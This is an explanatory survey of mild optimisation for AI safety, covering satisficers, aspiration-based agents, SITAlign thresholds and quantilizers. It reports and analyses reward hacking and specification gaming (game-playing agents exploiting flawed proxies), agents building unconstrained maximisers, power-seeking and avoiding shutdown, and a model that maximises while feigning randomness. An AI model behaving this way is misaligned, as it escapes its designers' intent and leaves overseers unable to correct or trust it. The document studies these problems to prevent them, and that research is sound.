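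Other commenters noticed that Sally has this problem because she judges one move at a time. If she chose a whole strategy in advance, she could plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite herself. Armstrong took this as further support, because such a satisficer would already be acting as a maximiser. But she would be maximising only because her level equals the best achievable result. If she needed 8.8, she could refuse the 9 with 60% probability and still reach her level without maximising. A satisficer may therefore have to maximise when its level is high, which is a reason for designers to set levels well below what is achievable.

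The more general worry is that a satisficer could build a separate maximiser to do the job, without changing itself. The maximiser might keep going long after the satisficer had stopped.

### Capped goals and the search for certainty

A capped utility function has a different weakness. *Mild optimization*, an Arbital encyclopedia entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates it with an agent that must paint one car pink. The agent's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds no utility. However, the agent can never be completely sure it has succeeded. It prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, and turning all the matter it can reach into pink cars might raise the chance slightly further. If using a little more energy always makes success more likely, the agent will use all the energy there is.

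The same thing can happen in the office. Suppose each supplier independently has a 10% chance of failing to deliver an order of three clips, and the agent's utility is 1 if the office gets at least three. One order gives a 90% chance of success, two give 99%, and twenty reduce the chance of failure to one in $10^{20}$. The agent prefers twenty orders to two, even though twenty would bring the office 54 clips on average.

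This argument assumes that extra effort costs the agent nothing. If success is worth 21 and each order costs 0.5, the second order adds 1.89 to the expected value and is worth placing, but the third adds only 0.19 and isn't. A cost term therefore stops this agent after two orders. But the cost term has to cover everything the agent might use up or damage. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent loses nothing by using up whatever the objective leaves out.

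A designer might instead accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Two orders are now enough, but twenty are also acceptable, so the agent still might not paint one car and stop. The 95% rule permits moderate effort, which the capped utility rules out, but doesn't require it.

### What makes optimisation mild

Mild optimisation means pursuing a goal without searching for ever more extreme ways to score higher. Unlike a cap or a target level, which is part of the goal, it concerns how the agent searches. In Arbital's example, a mild optimiser paints a car without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

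Mild optimisation is also different from low impact, which means changing little apart from the task. A low-impact agent could paint the car while trying as hard as possible to reduce its side effects to zero. Such extreme optimisation of the impact measure is likely to expose any flaw in how the designer defined impact. A mild optimiser tries less hard to optimise its measure, but it might find an easy solution with enormous side effects, such as starting a machine that goes on painting cars forever. Yudkowsky therefore recommends combining mild optimisation and low impact with a small goal that the agent can clearly achieve.

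The hardest requirement is reflective stability, which means that the agent would not choose to change how it makes decisions. A satisficer that can reach its level may be as willing to build a maximiser as another satisficer. Building a powerful optimiser may even take little effort, just as a person might write a program to avoid a tedious job. A definition of mild optimisation based only on the agent's own effort would count this as mild, so the definition must also include the optimisation done by anything the agent creates. Yudkowsky sees quantilizers as progress because they are not indifferent between staying as they are and rewriting themselves as maximisers, but he considers the general problem open.

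### A ceiling as well as a floor

A satisficer is willing to maximise because it only has to reach a minimum expected utility. If any policy reaches that minimum, the maximising policy does too. In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong (2017) considered an agent that must keep its expected utility within a range. If the top of the range is below the highest achievable expected utility, the maximising policy is no longer acceptable.

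This agent can make circular choices. Suppose it must keep its expected utility between 4 and 6, and it has three actions worth 0, 5 and 10. Someone will remove one at random, and the agent must commit in advance to a choice from each possible remaining pair. If it picks 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, its expected utility is 5. No utility maximiser could make all three choices, but any consistent ranking of the actions would put the agent's expected utility outside the range. The agent may also avoid useful information if learning more could move its expected utility outside the range.

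A more serious flaw is that an average can lie in the middle of a range when none of the outcomes do. An agent that needs an expected utility between 0.8 and 1 could follow an extreme policy worth 1 with a probability of 90% and otherwise do something worth 0, which averages 0.9. The ceiling stops it from maximising all the time, but it can still do so most of the time.

### Passing an aspiration through a plan

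SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, is developing agents that work with such ranges. The user gives the agent an aspiration, a set of acceptable values for the expected total of one or more measurements, which the agent doesn't try to maximise. For example, a request for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each becomes a set of acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and total cost. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an algorithm for fulfilling aspirations and proves that it works.

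With a single measurement, the aspiration is an interval. The agent first works backwards from the end of the task, calculating the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each situation. Then, working forwards, it shifts the interval up or down to fit what is reachable after each action it considers, narrowing it if necessary. If the interval had to move for an action, the agent picks at random between that action and one that errs in the other direction, with probabilities that keep the average inside the original interval. After seeing what happens, it passes a suitable interval on to the next step.

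Suppose the office wants an expected total of four to six clips and has two days to get them. On the first day, the agent can do nothing or order from an unreliable supplier, who is equally likely to deliver four clips or none. On the second day, it can buy between zero and six clips from a shop.

- Working backwards, the second day can add 0 to 6 clips. An order adds 2 on average, so the reachable expected totals are 2 to 8 with the order and 0 to 6 without it. The interval from 4 to 6 fits inside both, and the agent can choose either action. Suppose it places the order.
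- The interval from 4 to 6 is in the middle of the reachable range from 2 to 8. The algorithm passes on the middle of the second day's range, so the agent must now buy 2 to 4 clips on average, whether or not the delivery arrived. The expected total is 2 to 4 without the delivery and 6 to 8 with it, which averages 4 to 6, as required.

The agent could meet its second-day aspiration by buying three clips. But the algorithm also lets it choose an action freely and then balance that action with another. If it chooses to buy six, it can balance this with buying none, and may then buy six with a probability of up to two thirds. The table compares these choices with what a maximiser of the clip count would do after placing the same order.

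| Purchase on the second day | Average total | Possible totals | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 5 | 3 or 7 | 21 |
| Six with probability 2/3, otherwise none | 6 | 0, 4, 6 or 10 | 12 |
| Six, to maximise the count | 8 | 6 or 10 | 12 |

The first two rows both meet the aspiration, but the second is no better for the office than maximising the count. How the agent chooses among acceptable actions therefore matters as much as the aspiration. Even the first row falls short of the best plan, which is to buy five clips if the delivery fails and one if it arrives. The general scheme allows this correction, but the simple rule for one measurement doesn't make it.

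A second measurement, the square of the total, can help. The expected true value is ten times the average total minus the average of its square, so the designer could ask for an average total of 5 and an average square of at most 26. Every plan that meets this aspiration has an expected true value of at least 24. However, the designer must know how the true value depends on the total to set this aspiration. With several measurements, the intervals become convex sets, which are shapes without dents or holes, and the agent navigates between several reference policies rather than only the lowest and highest.

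### What the guarantee covers

Aspirations directly address the certainty objection. Measurements can record whether an event happens, so the user can ask for a 95% to 99% chance of a pink car. The agent then gains nothing by raising the probability within that range, and a plan that pushes it above 99% is unacceptable. The user can also cap the probability of a bad event, such as a jammed printer, if the agent's model can predict it.

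The reply to Armstrong's 2011 argument is partial. If the aspiration ends below the highest reachable total, becoming a maximiser for the whole task would overshoot it, but the agent might still maximise some of the time, as in the second row of the table. The proof also assumes a fixed decision procedure, so it doesn't cover whether an agent would build a maximiser to carry out part of its plan. If the user asks only for a minimum, the agent starts out as a kind of satisficer, although its later aspirations may shift away from the maximum as they shrink.

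Dima and colleagues propose to use the freedom that remains to make the agent safer. It could favour actions that stay close to a trusted default policy, or avoid situations where a malfunction could let it make the future very unpredictable. They advise having the agent choose at random, with higher probabilities for safer-looking actions, because minimising any of these risk scores outright would bring back the problem of optimising an imperfect measure. These precautions are reasonable, but nobody has proved that they prevent harm.

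They prove that the expected totals will fall within the aspiration if the aspiration is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct. The model must have a finite number of situations, and the agent must never return to one after leaving it. Including the time in each situation can satisfy the second condition. They have not proved how long the agent needs to find suitable reference policies. In experiments with random environments, the length of the search grew roughly in proportion to the number of measurements, and they conjecture that this holds for other well-behaved environments. They also report preliminary success with learning the reachable ranges from experience, but only for a single measurement.

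The larger problem is that an agent can meet its aspiration and still do harm, because the aspiration covers only what the designer measures. Unlike a maximiser, the agent has no constant incentive to sacrifice everything else for a slightly higher score, but it isn't required to protect anything else either. The size of the aspiration also matters. An agent that must produce exactly three trillion paperclips isn't maximising, but it would need a great deal of metal and could come into conflict with anyone who wanted that metal for something else.

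### Thresholds for language models

The constrained form of satisficing is the easiest to apply to current language models, which must be helpful, harmless and truthful at once. Developers often combine several rewards into a weighted sum, which lets the model trade one against another. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, a method that maximises one reward while keeping the others above set thresholds. It works while the model is generating text, so a developer can change the thresholds without retraining.

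A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each possible next token $z$, SITAlign estimates the score $Q_i(z)$ that the finished answer would get on reward $i$. It then looks for the token probabilities $\pi$ that solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}[Q_1(z)] - \beta_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}[Q_i(z)] \ge \beta_i \;\text{ for } i \ge 2$$

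Here $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities, $\beta_1$ sets the penalty for moving away from them, and the other $\beta_i$ are the thresholds. The solution has a simple form:

$$\pi(z) \;\propto\; \pi_0(z)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_1(z) + \sum_{i \ge 2} \lambda_i Q_i(z)}{\beta_1}\right)$$

This is still a weighted sum, but the thresholds determine the weights $\lambda_i$. A weight is zero when the answer clears the corresponding threshold comfortably, and positive when the answer would otherwise miss it. Harmlessness therefore affects the choice of words only when the answer would otherwise be too harmful.

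Finding the exact solution at every token would take too long, so SITAlign considers only ten candidate tokens, estimates their scores by having an existing model complete the answer, and calculates the weights from a quadratic approximation. The researchers prove limits on how far the result can fall short of the ideal solution, but these don't guarantee that every answer meets the thresholds. The constraint applies to the average score, so on a harmlessness scale from −36 to 0, equal chances of scoring 0 and −24 would meet a threshold of −12.

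The researchers tested SITAlign, using models with about 7 billion parameters, on three tasks that paired helpfulness with harmlessness, helpfulness with humour, and summary quality with faithfulness to the source. GPT-4 compared each answer with one from a baseline model, and the researchers counted how often the new answer won or tied. They set each threshold so that answers would win or tie half the time on the secondary quality. SITAlign beat a leading method that maximises a weighted sum by 22.3% on helpfulness in the harmlessness task, and by about 10% in the humour task. The weighted method did better on the secondary qualities, as one would expect, because SITAlign stops optimising for them once they reach their thresholds.

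That trade is good only if the thresholds are high enough. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers sorted one model's answers by their harmlessness scores and asked GPT-4 to judge them. GPT-4 rated over 90% of the answers that scored at least −12 as harmless, and the researchers used −12 as the threshold in the main test. Raising the threshold further made answers slightly more harmless at first, then had little effect, while helpfulness declined.

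These thresholds are low for serious uses. Up to one in ten of the answers above −12 may still have been harmful, and winning or tying half the time means little if the baseline is poor. The researchers describe the baseline's answer to a question about disposing of a dismembered body as unsafe. GPT-4 also helped to set the thresholds and then judged the results, so any blind spot would affect both. The researchers suggest refining the thresholds with human feedback and note that acceptable levels vary between users and situations. The developer, or whoever configures the system, must therefore still decide how much harm is acceptable.

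SITAlign also does not cap its main reward. It keeps selecting for whatever the helpfulness model scores highly, limited only by the KL penalty. The researchers leave open whether thresholds reduce overoptimisation. Thresholds could help when flawed answers also score badly on a secondary reward, but they would not block an answer that exploits the helpfulness model and passes the other tests.

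## Quantilization

A satisficer that accepts the first good-enough option may be safe or disastrous, depending on where it starts looking. A quantilizer instead starts from a specified base distribution of ordinary actions, ranks them by proxy reward, and draws at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 0.1$, it picks a random action from the highest-ranked tenth of what people usually do.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that must cure cancer. A maximiser with a carelessly specified objective might lower cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common. People almost never do this, so a quantilizer based on human behaviour would be unlikely to choose this plan, however well it scored.

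### The cap on hidden cost

Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution. Go down the list of actions from the highest proxy reward to the lowest until their base probabilities add up to at least $q$, and call the last action reached $b$. The quantilizer then chooses with these probabilities:

$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above } b \\ 1 - \sum_{a' \text{ above } b} \pi_0(a')/q & \text{if } a = b \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ ranks below } b \end{cases}$$

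With $q = 1$, the agent imitates the base distribution. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, the agent approaches a maximiser that considers only actions found in the base distribution.

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\pi_0$. For actions ranked above $b$, this follows directly from the formula. For $b$ itself, the base probabilities of the actions down to and including $b$ add up to at least $q$, so the probability left over for $b$ is at most $\pi_0(b)/q$.

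Now suppose each action has a hidden cost $c(a) \ge 0$ that the proxy leaves out, and that its average under the base distribution is $k$. Then

$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\, c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\, c(a) \;=\; \frac{k}{q}$$

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The designer needs to know only that dangerous actions are rare or mild enough in ordinary behaviour, not which actions they are.

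In the paperclip office, 60% of past orders were for two clips, 39.9% were for five and 0.1% were for twenty. A twenty-clip order leaves the office 225 units worse off than a five-clip order, so the average hidden cost is $k = 0.225$. The results below assume that the agent ranks orders by the number of clips.

| $q$ | Chance of a 20-clip order | Expected hidden cost | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
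| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.25% | 0.6 | 24.4 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2.3 | 22.8 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 225 | −200 |

The hidden cost equals $k/q$ in every row because the harmful orders have the highest proxy reward. If they had scored badly on the proxy, the quantilizer would have avoided them altogether.

### Why a quantilizer is the best rule of its kind

Taylor also proved that the $q$-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward of all rules whose expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the base distribution's for every possible cost function.

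To prove this, suppose a rule makes some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\pi_0$. If all the hidden cost lies in that action, the rule exceeds the limit. Every action's probability must therefore stay at or below $\pi_0(a)/q$. The rule that earns the most proxy reward under that cap gives the top actions as much probability as the cap allows and the rest none.

The theorem assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so the proxy may overrate an action but never underrate it. It also assumes the agent makes a single decision. Its guarantee is for the worst possible arrangement of costs, so a designer who knew something about where the costs lay could do better.

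A quantilizer limits how much more likely any action can become than it was under the base policy. This is stricter than the KL penalty that Kwa and colleagues studied, which a policy can evade by very occasionally giving an answer with an enormous error. If the base policy would give such an answer once in $10^{30}$ draws and the new policy gives it once in 10 million, the answer has become $10^{23}$ times as likely. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's answers, so such a rare answer hardly affects it.

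### A guarantee that rises and falls

Suppose proxy rewards under the base distribution follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. The average in the top fraction $q$ is then higher than the overall average by exactly $10\ln(1/q)$. If the hidden cost is $k = 0.1$, the quantilizer's guaranteed value, measured from the base distribution's average proxy reward, is

$$G(q) = 10\ln\frac{1}{q} - \frac{0.1}{q}$$

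| $q$ | Gain in proxy reward | Largest hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 23.0 | 1 | 22.0 |
| 0.01 | 46.1 | 10 | 36.1 |
| 0.001 | 69.1 | 100 | −30.9 |

The guarantee itself follows an inverted U as optimisation strength, $1/q$, increases. Its derivative with respect to $1/q$ is $10q - 0.1$, which is zero at $q = k/10 = 0.01$. Beyond this point, selecting harder continues to raise the proxy reward, but the possible hidden cost rises faster. The guarantee falls back to zero when $1/q$ is about 647, roughly 6.5 times the value of $1/q$ at the peak.

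The curve shows the most the designer can guarantee without knowing where the hidden costs lie. The true value may not follow it. If hidden costs were unrelated to the proxy, they would stay at 0.1 for every $q$, and stronger selection would always help.

That guarantee depends heavily on $k$. If $k is actually 1 instead of 0.1, the guarantee at $q = 0.01$ is −54 instead of 36. Demski and Garrabrant describe $q$ as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning. Taylor suggested having the agent do nothing unless its guaranteed value is positive, but this helps only if the designer has not underestimated $k$.

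### When the proxy can also underrate an action

The assumption that hidden costs are never negative matters. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, wrote the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden reward that can be positive or negative. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, and the hidden reward averages at least $-k$ over them. The reasoning is that a teacher may forget to mention a requirement but should still mostly respect it in their own behaviour.

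| Possible hidden reward | Best guarantee comes from | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's average proxy reward $-\,k/q$ |
| Never above $c$ | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's average proxy reward $-\,k/q - (1-q)c/q$ |
| Never below $-c$, with no upper limit | Maximising or imitating, whichever is better | Highest proxy reward $-\,c$, or average proxy reward of the demonstrations $-\,k$ |
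| No limit in either direction | Imitating | Average proxy reward of the demonstrations $-\,k$ |

Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can mask hidden harm. If ordinary actions can be better than they look by up to 1 unit, a hidden reward that averages −0.1 may combine benefits of nearly 1 with harms of nearly 1.1. A quantilizer may then keep the harms and drop the benefits. In the example above, allowing hidden rewards of up to $c = 1$ cuts the guarantee at $q = 0.01$ from 36 to −63. The best setting becomes $q = 0.11$, which guarantees only 13.

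With no upper limit, the guarantee disappears. No matter how bad the actions in the top fraction are, good enough actions further down the list could still bring the demonstrations' average up to $-k$. Imitation is safe in this case only because it keeps the good and bad actions in their original proportions. MIRI's announcement acknowledges that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. This may be common over long periods, because small choices can have large and unpredictable consequences.

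Carey then compared quantilizers with imitators and with reinforcement learners in three video games, each with a deliberately flawed proxy.

- In Mountain Car, the player must drive out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. The reinforcement learner stayed on the right-hand hill and didn't go to the finish.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot must stay up and move forwards, but the proxy rewards leaning forwards at the ankle. The reinforcement learner leaned forwards and fell over.
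- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The reinforcement learner trapped the ball.

The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to copy only the human games with the highest proxy rewards. They earned more true reward than the reinforcement learner in all three cases. In Hopper, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also did substantially better than the plain imitator, but those with larger $q$ did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

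Video Pinball was the only game where the theoretical guarantee for quantilizers applied, because its hidden reward was never positive. A lack of data may partly explain the disappointing result. Carey had 380 recorded games, so the top 1% contains about four, compared with about 38 for Hopper. A network trained on so few examples may be a poor copy of the true quantilizer, in which case the guarantee doesn't cover it. The experiments show that ranking and filtering demonstrations can avoid some bad exploits, but imitation alone also avoided them, often with better results.

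### Corrupted rewards

Quantilizing can also help when the reward signal is faulty. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward, so a maximiser would stay there forever. The paper's quantilizing agent instead explores every state it can reach, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$. The base distribution is therefore uniform over states, and the designer sets a minimum reward instead of a fraction $q$.

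Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a fraction $f$ of states may be corrupt, and the agent can stay wherever it likes. Suppose also that good states are plentiful, so that at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of states have a reward of $\delta$ or more. At worst, all the corrupt states qualify and are really worth nothing. The agent's true reward per step is then at least

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{f}{1-\delta}\right)$$

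This guarantee also rises and then falls as the minimum increases. A higher minimum makes the accepted uncorrupted states better but leaves fewer of them to outnumber the corrupt ones. The best minimum is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{f}$, which guarantees $(1 - \sqrt{f})^2$. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent should accept anything above about 0.97 and will lose at most about 0.06 per step compared with the best possible policy. Raising the minimum to 0.999 removes the guarantee entirely.

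The researchers tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile appeared to give a reward of 1 but really gave 0, and one, two or four goal tiles each gave 0.9. They compared their agent with Q-learning, a standard method that learns from experience how much reward each action leads to. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, alongside the average reward from choosing among the corrupt tile and the goal tiles with equal probability.

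| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, $\delta = 0.2$ | Quantilizer, $\delta = 0.8$ | Even draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizer did far better with two or four goal tiles, but its results varied a lot between runs depending on which tile it picked. With one goal tile, its success depended strongly on the minimum. This is odd because both minimums admit the same two tiles, so the program may not have followed the theory exactly.

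Most environments don't let an agent collect reward by standing still. Drawing from the highest-scoring policies instead could fail, because thousands of them might lead to the shower. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a more general agent that groups policies by the states that supply their reward, then draws so that separate sources of reward have a fair chance of being chosen. They consider it impractical because the agent would have to evaluate every possible policy, and its guarantee is often weak.

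### Many decisions in a row

Taylor's bound applies to a single choice, but most agents make thousands. If an agent quantilizes each step separately, the factors of $1/q$ multiply, so a sequence of $n$ choices can become $(1/q)^n$ times as likely as under the base distribution.

| Steps | Largest increase with $q = 0.5$ at every step | $q$ at every step for a total increase of at most 100 |
|---|---|---|
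| 1 | 2 times | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 0.63 |
| 100 | $10^{30}$ times | 0.955 |
| 1,000 | $10^{301}$ times | 0.995 |

To keep the total increase to a factor of 100 over a thousand steps, the agent can discard only the worst 0.5% of actions at each step, so it barely differs from an imitator.

A quantilizer can rank whole plans instead of quantilizing each step separately. Suppose it picks two numbers between 0 and 1, its score is their sum, and its base distribution is uniform. Quantilizing each number separately with $q = 1/8$ gives two numbers above 0.875 and an average total of 1.88, but makes those pairs 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing the pair with the same $q$ allows any two numbers that add up to at least 1.5. The average total falls to 1.67, but no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely. For long plans, however, there are far too many possibilities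 to list and rank.

Whether the multiplication matters depends on how harm arises. If each step does its own harm and the harms add up, quantilizing every step with $q = 0.5$ at most doubles the expected total. Taylor gave an extreme example in which the harm depends on the whole sequence of steps. A trading program buys or sells one share each minute, and its base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the record as a program. Quantilizing at most doubles the probability of each trade, but the right sequence of trades would launch a dangerous AI.

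Vanessa Kosoy found a middle way for problems in which the agent moves between a finite number of states and each state has a reward and an unknown penalty. The agent maximises its expected reward minus a safety term:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim Z_\pi}[R(s)] \;-\; k \,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_0(s)}$$

Here $Z_\pi(s)$ is the share of time policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with earlier steps counting for more, and $Z_0(s)$ is the share under the trusted policy. If the trusted policy spends 0.1% of its time in some state and $\pi$ spends 1% there, the ratio is 10 whether the task lasts ten steps or a million, because the factors no longer multiply.

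*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) also showed that a computer can find this agent's best policy exactly in polynomial time, meaning the work grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger. But the agent must know how its actions change the state, and harm must be assigned to individual states. In Taylor's trading example, the state would have to include the whole record of trades, and the enormous ratios would return.

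The same multiplication happens when many agents act at once. Suppose 1% of a bank's customers withdraw all their savings on an ordinary day, which the bank can easily handle. An adviser with $q = 0.01$ could recommend withdrawal every time. If every customer used a copy of that adviser, the bank would fail, even though each recommendation would be harmless if other people behaved as usual. A developer could treat all the copies as one agent and quantilize their joint behaviour, so that a bank run becomes at most 100 times as likely as it is now. The developer would then need a base distribution that describes how whole groups behave, and the copies would need to coordinate.

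### Where the base distribution comes from

All these guarantees assume a trustworthy base distribution, and the obvious source is a model of human behaviour. But a very accurate model may predict a person's next action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A less accurate model gives it more options, but some of them come from the model's mistakes rather than from anything a person would do.

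The designer also has to estimate the hidden harm of ordinary behaviour, which is difficult when disasters are rare. If 3,000 ordinary actions pass without a disaster, the designer can be 95% confident that the chance of one is at most about 1 in 1,000 per action. But a 0.001-quantilizer can multiply that chance by up to 1,000, so a disaster could still be certain. To keep the chance below 1% with $q = 0.01$, the designer would need about 30,000 actions without a disaster, and the future would have to resemble the past.

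A uniform distribution needs no human data, but the result depends on how the designer counts actions. If the office's catalogue lists boxes of two, five and twenty clips, a uniform draw picks twenty a third of the time. If it lists the twenty-clip box in ten colours, the chance rises to ten in twelve, even though the colour doesn't matter. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example in which one action leads to a good state and many lead to a corrupt one. Agents that randomize their choice of action nearly always end up in the corrupt state, whereas an agent that picks between the two states at random has an even chance of ending up in either.

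Using real frequencies largely solves the counting problem. If people order twenty clips one time in a thousand, offering ten colours divides that probability among the colours without changing the total. Counting states can also work, but someone must decide what makes two states different, and that decision affects the guarantee.

### Short programs, power and successors

According to a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, quantilizers are nothing new. For practical purposes, a $q$-quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimiser that must describe its strategy in about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, which is 7 bits for $q = 0.01$ and 20 bits for one in a million. One direction of the argument relies on the fact that if strategies with shorter descriptions count for more, a strategy with a short description makes up a fair share of all strategies. For the other direction, imagine a numbered list of random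 strategies. One of the top millionth will probably appear within the first few million entries, so about 20 bits are enough to point to it. The post's conclusion is that quantilizers fail too, since safety researchers already doubted that restricting an AI's output would make it safe.

The equivalence concerns how well the two agents score on the proxy, not how much hidden harm they do. The restricted optimiser always picks the highest-scoring short strategy, even if it is a catastrophe. A quantilizer would pick that strategy only some of the time, with a probability that is still capped. The argument also assumes a base distribution that favours short descriptions. A short program that launches a dangerous AI may be fairly likely under such a distribution but extremely unlikely among the things people normally do. The objection does work against a quantilizer that draws from random programs.

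Alexander Turner's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises a different worry about reassigning an agent's goals among the outcomes it can reach. If most of those outcomes require the agent to gain or keep power, many kinds of decision-maker, including quantilizers, will tend to do so under most goals.

Suppose an agent can reach ten outcomes, one of which is being shut down, and somebody ranks them at random. A maximiser keeps running unless shutdown ranks first, so it keeps running 90% of the time. A quantilizer with $q = 0.2$ and a uniform base distribution picks at random between the top two outcomes. It always keeps running in the 80% of rankings where shutdown is not in the top two, and half the time in the other 20%, so it also keeps running 90% of the time overall.

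A uniform draw with no goal would give the same average. Both the paper and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) define quantilization with a uniform base distribution, so the agent starts with a strong tendency to keep running. If the base distribution were human behaviour, and people tried to seize control of an institution once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer would try to at most once in 10,000. It might still seek money and influence often, because people do.

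A quantilizer might also build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI's announcement argues that this is less likely than with a satisficer, because maximising is not necessarily a good way to quantilize and handing control to a maximiser may be very unlikely under the base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a quantilizer has no special reason to make the agents it builds quantilizers too. If people set up a powerful optimiser in one of every 1,000 comparable decisions, the cap allows a 0.01-quantilizer to do so up to 10% of the time. People probably did this far less often in 2015 than they do now that they routinely delegate work to AI agents.

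### Setting the limit from evidence

$q$ should depend on how reliable the proxy is. In 2023 Jeremy Gillen proposed setting it with a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on a learned model's average error on new cases like those it was trained on. The designer trains a model to predict the value of different policies, bounds its average error under the base distribution, and calculates the policy with the best guaranteed value. As the evidence about the proxy improves, the agent can optimise harder, which corresponds to a smaller $q$. In Gillen's illustrations, the equivalent $q$ ranges from 0.63 to 0.02.

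If the bound is on the average difference between proxy and true reward, the best policy is a quantilizer. Gillen represents uncertainty in more detail, with a probability distribution over possible reward functions. The best policy then sometimes excludes the highest-scoring actions because their estimated values are too unreliable. This would help in the paperclip office, where an agent that ignored the top 0.1% of past orders and drew from the next 39.9% would always buy five clips.

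The bounds may be too loose to be very useful. Gillen cites a bound of about 16% on the error rate of a program that recognises handwritten digits, when the actual rate is about 1.8%. If the designer in the earlier example could likewise show only that $k$ is at most 0.9, nine times its real value, they would choose $q = 0.09$, and the guarantee under the real $k$ would be about 23 instead of 36. Testing the model on held-out data usually gives a tighter bound. Neither method gives much information about situations that never occur under the base distribution, although a quantilizer avoids those. Gillen also expects developers to be tempted to bypass a limit that makes their system less capable.

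### The price in performance

The temptation to lower $q$ is the most serious practical objection, because the cap on how much likelier an action can become applies to brilliant actions as well as terrible ones. If a person would think of a particular cure once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer will propose it at most once in 10,000. Lowering $q$ to one in a million would remove that limit, but would also allow up to a million times the hidden harm expected from the person.

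The objection is weaker when ordinary behaviour is already good and the task needs only a modest improvement. A developer can approximate a quantilizer for a language model by generating many answers, scoring them, and picking one at random from the top fraction $q$. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar limit, since it makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as before. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant that sets the number of samples separately from the limit on how far the answers may move from the original model, so generating more samples need not increase reward hacking.

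These methods select from finished answers, which is easier than building an agent that quantilizes everything it does. LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. A co-author of a proposal for risk-averse AI from Forethought, a research organisation, likewise called training a quantilizer an open problem. Training normally rewards a model for raising its score, and a model that learned to maximise while appearing to choose at random could be hard to tell from a real quantilizer.

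## Homeostatic and bounded objectives

Satisficing and quantilization limit the damage from a proxy that keeps rising. Another approach is to give the agent a homeostatic objective, which rewards keeping a quantity near a target and penalises both too little and too much. The name comes from homeostasis, the process by which living things keep their temperature, blood sugar and similar quantities within narrow limits.

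The office's true value is already an objective of this kind:

$$V(x) = 10x - x^2 = 25 - (x - 5)^2$$

Written this way, the formula subtracts the square of the distance from a target of five clips, which is why maximising it is harmless.

### Penalising distance from a target

If $h$ is the current level, $h^*$ the target and $w$ the width of a tolerance band, a simple homeostatic reward is

$$r(h) = -\max(0,\; |h - h^*| - w)$$

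With a target of five clips and a tolerance of one, the agent receives no penalty for holding four to six clips, a penalty of 1 for seven and a penalty of 14 for twenty. This tolerance band keeps the agent from correcting trivial deviations. The certainty objection to capped goals still applies, because the agent can never be completely sure that the count is inside the band.

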